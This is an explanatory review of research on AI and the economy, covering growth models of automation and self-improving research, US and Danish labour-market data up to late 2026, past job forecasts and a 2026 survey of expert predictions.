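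Jones and Tonetti build a growth model from US history. They asked ChatGPT to list the main tasks in several industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each one since 1950. Combining the results with official productivity data, they concluded that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at individual tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the US private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. The weakest part of the analysis is ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate, which they call "heroic". If the true rate was half that estimate, the machines' minimum lead over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

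They then let AI automate both production and research and ran the model forward twice. In one run, the whole economy automates at its historical pace, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. In the other run, every machine improves as fast as machines in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth in this run starts at 4.2%, about double the actual rate, so it is better read as a thought experiment than a forecast.

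In this model, growth eventually explodes if a single number, the strength of the feedback from automation to new ideas and back, is above 1. Jones and Tonetti get 0.95 for the historical run and 2.06 for the computer run. Their approximate formula for it is:

(0.5% + automation rate ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ 3%

Each year in the historical run, people improve at their tasks by 0.5%, firms automate 1.7% of the remaining tasks, and total output grows by 3%. If s is 0.5 instead of 0.3 and nothing else changes, the result rises from about 1 to 1.3, and the cautious run becomes explosive. The explosion might still take a very long time, since weak links delay it by about 40 years even in the computer run.

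Critics of this work mostly accept the model but dispute how fast it assumes automation will happen. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of 30% or more by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. Someone who expects that within ten years AGI will be able to learn any desk job has already rejected the assumption that automation will continue at the pace of the past 70 years.

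### Research that improves itself

Most models of long-run growth include a rule for how quickly people find new ideas. A common one is:

growth rate of knowledge = researchers^L × knowledge^(−B)

L measures how much a larger research force speeds up progress. At L = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but at L = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers because they duplicate one another's work. B measures how much harder ideas become to find. At B = 1, each doubling of knowledge halves the growth that the same researchers can produce.

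When people do the research, these forces lead to steady growth. If L is 0.5, B is 1 and the number of researchers rises by 4% a year, knowledge grows by 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops rising, growth slows toward zero.

AI could change this because knowledge itself can create researchers. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more copies of an AI system. If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to knowledge, the rule becomes:

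growth rate of knowledge = knowledge^(L − B)

Growth then accelerates if L is greater than B. Suppose L = 0.8, B = 0.5, and knowledge first doubles in 10 years. The next doubling takes 8.1 years and the one after it 6.6. Because each doubling takes about 19% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into about 53 years, which is how growth models produce "infinite" incomes. Real incomes can't become infinite, so the model must stop applying at some point before then. If L = 0.5 and B = 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last and progress slows.

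Researchers can't easily measure L and B separately, but they can estimate the ratio L/B by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of its results. A ratio above 1 means acceleration. The estimate for the whole US economy comes from work by Bloom and colleagues (2020), and Tadepalli gathers the others, which concern software:

| Field | Central estimate of L/B | Range |
|---|---|---|
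| US economy as a whole | 0.32 | |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI's efficiency on a fixed set of tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, lower estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, higher estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

In the wider economy, ideas get harder to find too quickly for research alone to cause an explosion. For AI software, some central estimates are above 1 and others are below it, and only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1.

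Tadepalli, who made the third of these estimates, objects that the simple rule treats enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. It implies that some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead applies the task model to research itself, where AI can do some of the tasks and people must do the rest. For research to keep accelerating in this model, AI must take over the remaining tasks quickly enough that they don't become a bottleneck. It must also become efficient enough to supply ever more labour for the tasks it already does, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more work as AI takes on more tasks.

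To estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI can complete half the time. The condition on automation looks likely to hold, with a ratio of 3.45 where 1 is enough. The condition on efficiency is very close to the threshold, at 1.07. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate one. The more useful result is that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

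The model leaves out the chips that laboratories need to run experiments and train new systems. If a shortage of chips limits progress, additional AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for results.

Improving software is also only one way AI could speed up its own progress. AI could help design better chips, and the income it earns could pay for more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives software improvements about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by themselves, better chip technology 65%, and greater chip production 80%. These estimates are judgments, but it makes sense that the odds rise in this order, because building more factories doesn't require new ideas.

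Feedback loops can combine to overcome weak returns in each. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research fields that help one another and an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. In their simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years after AI takes over all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti also include automated research, so the two papers differ more over how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks than over whether research feeds back on itself.

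### The case for explosive growth

The broadest argument for explosive growth relies more on reinvestment than on brilliant AI scientists. Davidson (2021) pointed out that economic growth accelerated for most of history. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. This loop broke around 1900, when families in richer countries began having fewer children and extra output no longer led to extra people. If AI can do human work, an economy can again turn output into workers, this time by building computers. Davidson tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if AI becomes sufficiently advanced.

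Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) quantify this argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Under the standard assumption, an economy that copies every factory and every worker produces exactly twice as much. New ideas raise output further, so each round of investment increases output more than proportionally and growth accelerates. In their model, growth explodes if L/B plus the returns to copying exceeds 1, where returns of 1 mean that doubling the inputs doubles output. With the whole-economy estimate of 0.32 for L/B, the returns to copying must be above 0.68. An L/B of 0.32 is far too low for a research explosion, but it is high enough for explosive growth once AI can also do the other work.

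Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the literature on AI and growth, likewise conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, while automating research might not do so by itself. (In their models wages may rise or fall.)

Erdil and Besiroglu also work out a case with no technological progress at all. An economy invests part of its output in digital workers, each as productive as an average US worker, and in the other machines they need. Growth exceeds 30% a year if:

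cost of a digital worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output saved)^(10/7)

One calculation puts the cost of a digital worker at about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a rough estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that cost, an economy needs to save about 20% of its output, as Western countries have often done. But if the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is also within the range of estimates, a digital worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced.

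That tenfold error would delay the result by only about eight years, because the price of a given amount of computing was halving about every two and a half years. The larger problem is that the price covers a digital brain without a body, and a robot body might cost far more than the computer.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance that AI will both automate work widely and then cause explosive growth by 2100. Their estimate is higher than Davidson's, even though his assumes advanced AI and theirs includes the possibility that widespread automation doesn't happen. If widespread automation has an 80% chance, their estimate implies about a 63% chance of explosive growth once automation has happened.

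### What might hold growth back

Some limits on growth are physical, such as the amount of land and the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that these limits are far away. By their figures, this sunlight carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and cities and towns cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. That leaves room for output to grow a hundredfold even if nothing becomes more efficient, which is enough for 17 years of growth at 30% a year.

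This reply shows how large the economy could become but not how fast anyone could build it. Power stations, mines and chip factories take years to construct. The highest growth that Erdil and Besiroglu cite is China's, which was about 10% a year for long periods and 15% in a single year. They argue that a country building with AI's help could double that figure. This is plausible, but no country has done it, and China could copy technology that already existed.

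Governments could also prevent AI from doing certain work, for example by requiring a human doctor or judge. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the gains from AI would be so large that countries would compete to allow it. Their main historical example is England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial methods to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers often got workers, machines and blueprints out of the country anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. The example supports their claim that one country can't keep a valuable technology from others. It is weaker evidence about domestic licensing rules. Doctors and lawyers have kept such rules in place for generations, and the rules can preserve a bottleneck long after a machine could remove it.

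In the task model, it doesn't matter whether a task is left to people because the law bans AI from doing it, AI can't do it, or customers insist on a human. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may go on doing for decades include running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. If such tasks make up 5% of the total, s is 0.3 and freed workers don't move into them, AI can raise output less than fourfold. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year. If s is 0.5 and freed workers can move, output could rise 400-fold with the same 5% of tasks left to people. Explosive growth is therefore possible even if some work can only be done by people, but it must eventually end.

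Unreliable AI could leave a larger share of tasks to people. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case where AI is so hard to control that people must keep 25% of tasks, with s at one third. Output could then rise eightfold at most. That is enough for about eight years of 30% growth if the gains come in quick succession, but growth would not reach 30% if they were spread over 20 years. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that these values could well block explosive growth, but consider both unfavourable choices. They also thought values of s below about one third were probably outside the plausible range, though Jones and Tonetti's main value is 0.3.

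Another objection is that demand might not keep up with output. Doubling the population can double the economy because there are twice as many people to feed and house. Digital workers don't need food or housing, so people would each have to consume far more, and without new products they might not want to. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that this objection has some force if AI fails to speed up research, but they reply that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times without new inventions.

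Finally, AI might take over tasks so slowly that even a huge total gain never produces rapid growth. A 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years would mean growth of about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the gains would not be spread evenly over time. If AI takes over 1% of tasks each year, growth is slow for decades and then extremely fast, because the last tasks matter most. But the fast growth comes only if AI eventually does nearly every task, so it would not happen if AI stopped at 80%.

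### Why past data cannot settle the question

Economists can estimate s only from past changes, such as how firms adjusted when wages rose by a few per cent relative to the price of machines. The worked example applies such an estimate to an economy in which people do 1% of the tasks, and nobody knows whether it still holds there. The last few tasks might be the hardest to do without, in which case s would fall as automation advanced. Or firms might redesign products to avoid the scarce tasks, which they have little reason to do today.

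Measures of past automation depend on how one counts. ChatGPT estimated that machines were doing 81% of the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's lists by 2023, yet workers still received 58% of income in US business. Most of the automated tasks were things like threshing grain, welding car bodies and copying figures. The studies of s use data from decades in which people did nearly all of the management, design and research, so those data don't cover an economy in which machines do that work too.

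The research parameters have the same weakness, because every estimate of L/B for software comes from a period when people directed the research. During the period Tadepalli studied, the leading laboratories more than doubled their staff each year. A million copies of one AI system might duplicate one another's work more than a million people do, because the copies think alike, which would make L lower than in the past. They might also share results instantly and waste less effort, which would make L higher.

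More data might not settle the disagreement soon enough to help. Jones and Tonetti compared three futures, assuming automation continues at its historical pace. In the first, AI ends up doing every task and growth eventually explodes. In the second, 3% of tasks always need people and growth falls to about 0.5% a year. The third is in between. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

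## What data on jobs, wages and productivity can and cannot show

Growth models alone can't determine which future is coming, so economists have also looked for early signs in current data. They now have four years of payrolls, wages and national accounts from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The clearest pattern so far is that US firms are hiring fewer young people for jobs whose tasks AI can do, but economists disagree about whether AI is the cause.

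### The national figures in late 2026

US output per hour of work rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew while hours worked stayed the same. Output per hour rose 2.4% over the whole year, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Unlike total factor productivity, this measure also rises when workers get more equipment.

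The Bureau had first put the quarter's growth at 3.6%. A revision of 1.3 points in one quarter changes growth over the year by about 0.3 points, which is more than four times the yearly gain that Acemoglu expects from AI. Nobody could see a gain that small in these statistics, and even one ten times as large would take years to separate from ordinary ups and downs.

The job figures are just as hard to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Unemployment still fell because the workforce had shrunk by a million people over the year. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that rising productivity could explain the weak hiring, since firms that get more from each worker need fewer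 new ones. Carl Weinberg of the consultancy High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong", arguing that firms can't add jobs when nearly everyone who wants one is already working.

Pay should help decide between these explanations, because scarce workers can ask for more. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, which counts against a shortage of workers. But on the Bureau's broader measure, which includes benefits, hourly pay rose 0.7% faster than prices in the year to the third quarter.

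### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals can hide large changes in small groups. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI. Exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, are those in which language models could speed up many tasks. The researchers used monthly records from the payroll company ADP and adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm.

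A year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, put the gap at 19%. Their sample had 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, a gap of 19%

The gap has widened less than the two headline numbers imply, because this simpler measure already gave 15% for July 2025. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

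Several details point to AI. The fall came mainly from reduced hiring, and mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. The fall remains when the researchers exclude technology firms, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But the researchers don't claim that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data.

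A Danish study tests the cause more directly. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Among all workers who used chatbots, the data rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2%.

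If AI were replacing junior staff, the firms that use it should have cut more junior jobs than other firms. The Danish result is therefore strong evidence against the simplest version of the AI explanation, but it leaves others open. A firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon. A firm that uses AI well may also take customers from one that doesn't, so jobs disappear at the second firm. The Danish records also end in December 2024, when AI at work mostly meant chatbots that answered questions and agents could not yet complete long tasks by themselves.

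Two studies of US graduates also seem to conflict, but their results can both be true because they cover different groups and outcomes. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment of new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees initially fell by five percentage points and their earnings by 13%. It attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Their main comparison covers graduates of every subject, and a programmer who takes a job in a café counts as employed.

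Studies of the whole workforce have found little effect from AI. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Martha Gimbel and colleagues, found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but that the acceleration began before AI came into wide use. It also found no visible relation between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. The Budget Lab's October 2026 update again found no clear sign of an effect, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

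This method would probably miss the change that the Stanford researchers found. If young people in exposed jobs made up 3% of all workers, a 19% fall in their number would reduce total employment by less than 0.6%. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also find a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and infer only a slight effect on total unemployment.

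### What wages add

Davis (2026), in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, found that pay had not fallen in jobs exposed to AI, although both employment and pay should fall if AI simply replaced workers. Employment in US computer systems design fell by 5% after the autumn of 2022, but average weekly wages there rose by 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. Across 205 occupations, exposure to AI was unrelated to wage growth.

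Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, then separated occupations by how much more they pay experienced workers than beginners. Where experience brought no extra pay, a standard increase in AI exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. Where experience raised pay a lot, as in law, it was associated with wage growth about 0.2 points higher. Davis's explanation is that AI can supply textbook knowledge but not the judgment people acquire on the job, so it competes with beginners and makes experienced staff more useful.

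Average wages can also rise because lower-paid workers leave, even if nobody gets a raise. A firm with five juniors on $1,000 a week and five seniors on $2,000 pays an average of $1,500. If two juniors leave and aren't replaced, the average rises to $1,625. Some of the wage growth in computer systems design may come from this effect, since young workers account for most of the lost jobs.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, found nearly the reverse. It used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, and reported 6.7% lower real wage growth in highly exposed occupations but no effect on employment. The largest fall, 24.3%, was among service workers. Low-paid Americans had unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so their slower pay growth after 2023 may have little to do with AI.

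### Why users' own reports are unreliable

Asking workers whether AI makes them faster may not get round these problems, because their estimates can be wrong. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

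This trial's finding that AI slowed programmers down is now old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers, and published the first findings in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero.

The trial had also become hard to run. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial underestimated its benefit, which METR thought likely. Within a year, the best estimate had changed from a slowdown to a probable speed-up of unknown size. The finding about self-reports has held up better because it doesn't depend on which model people use.

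In the Danish survey, 19% of workers at workplaces that combined encouragement, training and a company chatbot said that AI saved them more than an hour a day. They may have been as mistaken as METR's programmers. Or the savings may be real but not show up in records of pay and hours, because 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other work.

### Why gains can arrive late

A technology that transforms an economy may still take decades to affect productivity. The economic historian Paul David made this point about electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners arranged the machines around it on several floors.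 Replacing the engine with one large motor saved some fuel. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and built single-floor factories laid out in the order of the work. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) call the resulting pattern the *productivity J-curve*, in which measured productivity first understates progress and then overstates it. A firm that adopts a new technology must also retrain its staff and redesign its work. That effort is an investment, but national accounts mostly don't count it as one. If a firm whose 100 workers each produce one unit a day assigns five of them to redesigning its work around AI, measured output falls to 95 units, and productivity appears to fall by 5%. If the new system later lets all 100 workers produce 115 units, productivity appears to jump by 21%, although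 the true gain over the starting point is 15%.

Denmark's data look like the early part of this curve. Most employers in the exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some way, and about 17% of users at those workplaces had new tasks such as checking AI's output, but earnings and hours hadn't changed. A technology with no large gains to offer would look the same at this stage, so the J-curve can't be used to predict a boom, though it explains why weak data don't rule one out. AI may also shorten the delay, since a capable agent, unlike an electric motor, can do some of the redesign itself.

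GDP leaves out some gains. If someone pays a lawyer $500 for a will, GDP includes the $500. If a free chatbot drafts an equally good will and the person spends the $500 on a bicycle, GDP includes only the bicycle, although the person also has the will.

### How wages can rise before they fall

Delay is one reason a slow future and a transformative one can produce the same early data. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh give another in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over increasingly complex ones. In their business-as-usual scenario, there is no limit to how complex human work can be, so some tasks always remain for people and wages keep rising. In their AGI scenarios, there is a limit, which machines reach in either five or 20 years. Wages also rise at first in these scenarios, but they later collapse.

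The task model from the discussion of growth can show why. In this example, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and the economy has nine machines for every worker. A machine is as productive as a person on any task it can do. The wage equals the output that one more worker would add.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
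| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

When machines do 50% of the tasks, they do them in abundance, so people's work limits output and each extra worker is worth a lot. As machines take over more tasks, people crowd into the few that remain, and their work becomes less scarce. At 90%, every task gets the same amount of work whether people or machines do it, so an extra worker is worth exactly as much as an extra machine.

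Wages also depend on how quickly firms build machines. With 90 machines per worker instead of nine, the wage at 90% automation would be about 28 instead of 1, because people's tasks would again limit output. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation and investment. Once machines can do everything, however, the wage in this example is 1 whether there are nine machines per worker or 90. It could still rise if AI also sped up invention enough to make both machines and people more productive.

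An economist who saw this economy at 50% automation would find the same high wages, full employment and rising output whether automation was about to stop there or continue to 100%. Good job and wage figures in 2026 are therefore weak evidence about how AGI would affect workers.

### Signs that could tell the futures apart

Weak evidence should still change a forecast slightly. Suppose someone considers a slow future and a transformative one equally likely, and thinks unemployment below 5% in late 2026 had a 90% chance in the slow future and a 75% chance in the transformative one. Seeing 4.0% should raise their probability of the slow future from 50% to about 55%. An indicator is more useful when its probability differs greatly between the two futures.

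A falling labour share is a sign that machines are taking over tasks, but it doesn't show whether they will take over all of them. In the table, the share falls well before wages do, but in the example it also falls if automation stops halfway. In the US nonfarm business sector, the share was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. However, it had been falling since about 2000, long before ChatGPT.

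Data on older workers would be more informative. Davis's explanation implies that senior staff are safe as long as AI lacks practical judgment. If their employment and pay also began to fall in the exposed occupations, AI would probably have started to supply that judgment. Data on who does the new tasks created by AI would help too. In Denmark, people have taken on such tasks, including checking AI's output. In earlier waves of automation, new tasks created by the technology kept people employed. If firms gave the new tasks to AI from the start, people would lose that source of jobs.

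It would also matter if firms that adopt AI began to shed workers faster than similar firms that don't, since the Danish study found no such difference. Together, these changes would be strong evidence of a transformative future. If they had a 30% chance of appearing by 2030 in a transformative future and a 2% chance in a slow one, seeing them should raise someone's probability of the transformative future from 50% to about 94%. Not seeing them would lower it only to about 42%, so several more years without these changes would be weak evidence for a slow future.

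### How past job forecasts have fared

The best-known forecast of AI's effect on jobs comes from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne (2013), who put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended those judgments to 702. Ten years later the US had about 20 million more jobs. This doesn't refute their forecast, because they estimated what computers could do and didn't predict how many jobs would disappear. Many readers took it as a forecast of unemployment, which has so far proved wrong. The estimate depended heavily on the method. Melanie Arntz and colleagues (2016) looked at the tasks individual workers do instead of judging whole occupations, and put 9% of jobs in rich countries at high risk.

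Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has since become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but US hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, as Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, regulators and insurers are slow to accept a scan that no human has read, and hospitals order more scans when reading them gets faster. Hinton has since said that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

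In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later unemployment was 4.0%, slightly lower than when he spoke. The earliest date has passed, but the latest is May 2030. To reach 10% by then, unemployment would have to rise by six points in three and a half years, which is possible, since it rose by five in under two years during the financial crisis that began in 2007. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that he expected more displacement by now, according to Fairlie and Wu. They also quote Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, as fearing that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years, but they found no such spike in their data.

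Where these forecasts can be checked, they all erred in the same direction, which is a reason to discount the next warning. But four famous examples are a small and unrepresentative sample. Radiologists kept their jobs largely because AI could do only part of their work, and a system that could do all of it would remove that protection.

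## What experts predict and where they disagree

A survey can show what a profession as a whole believes, which a few famous forecasts can't. The most detailed survey of AI's economic effects is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The typical economist who took part expects AI to improve greatly by 2030 and US growth to stay at about 2.5% a year.

### The survey's three scenarios

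The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Its results cover 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first taking into account everything they believed about AI, and then assuming that AI would progress at one of three speeds up to the end of 2030.

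In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk, and it finishes years of research in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

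Karger and colleagues counted an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. They also told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely firms use it, so respondents could predict slow adoption even if AI progressed rapidly.

### What each group expects

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's average probability for the rapid scenario and its median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the average yearly rate for 2045 to 2049. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

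| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Growth, overall forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Growth if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 80% interval for growth if rapid | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |
| Participation rate, overall | 58.3% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
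| Participation rate if rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, overall | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth if rapid | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The economists expect growth in the late 2040s to stay close to its recent level, while other forecasters expect it to fall. The economists' overall forecast is 2.5%, and growth averaged 2.4% from 2021 to 2025. The two other forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison were 1.3% and 1.6%.

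If growth rose gradually to 3.5%, the US economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, a quarter larger than the $43.7 trillion that the overall forecast implies. The last ten-year period with faster growth was 1992 to 2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey.

The participation rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025 and was last below 60% for a whole year in the 1960s, when far fewer women had jobs. Some of the fall to 55% would happen anyway as the population ages. To isolate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which economists expect 59.2%. The difference is 4.2% of about 270 million adults, or 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

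The richest tenth of US households held 71% of the country's wealth in 2023, and last held 80% in 1939. Economists nonetheless expect the median household to gain from faster progress. They forecast that its yearly income in 2050, in today's prices, will be $100,000 in the rapid scenario and about $93,000 overall. It was about $81,000 in 2023. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the labour share to fall from 55% to 45%, while AI experts expect it to fall to 40%. AI experts also expect higher unemployment, at 8% compared with the economists' 6%.

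These medians don't show how extreme some forecasts were. A quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more in 2050 if progress is rapid. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges instead of taking medians, the combined forecast gave a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050 after rapid progress.

### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

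Before this survey, the economist Tom Cunningham had proposed an explanation for the spread of forecasts, which Karger and colleagues cite. He thought most forecasters would predict similar economic effects from a given AI system, but they expect different systems to arrive.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 published studies. Twelve, mostly from economists, banks and international organisations, predict that AI will add between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. The other two predict growth of 18% and 30% a year. Most of the low forecasts assume that AI affects a limited set of tasks. Acemoglu, for example, assumed 4.6% of tasks, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs left out outdoor and physical work. The two high forecasts come from models in which AI eventually does all or nearly all tasks. Both Cunningham and *The economic alignment problem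 of artificial intelligence* (2026) conclude that AI researchers mostly expect AGI and economists mostly do not.

But modellers don't necessarily believe their models' assumptions. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the model that produced the 30% figure, said he did not expect such growth in the US within ten years. A list of models can therefore show which assumptions lead to high growth, but not what people disagree about. Finding that out requires asking the same people about both AI and the economy, as Karger and colleagues did.

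Their method can be pictured as a lottery. First, draw a scenario, either rapid progress or one of the two slower ones, using the economists' average probabilities. Next, draw one of the economists, favouring those who think that scenario likely. Finally, draw a growth rate from the range that this economist considers plausible in that scenario. After many rounds the results form a wide spread, and statisticians measure its width by the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Karger and colleagues split the variance into four parts:

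| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation rate, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure of the outcome at a given pace of AI | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Economists disagree about the outcome at a given pace | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist is unsure how fast AI will progress | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

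Most of the spread in forecasts of 2030 growth comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. About 98% of the disagreement between economists concerns economics rather than AI (a ratio of 16.1 to 0.3), which is the opposite of what Cunningham claims.

The 0.3% is easy to misread. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI's abilities. That figure combines the last two rows of the table, and nearly all of it comes from individual economists' uncertainty about AI rather than disagreement between them.

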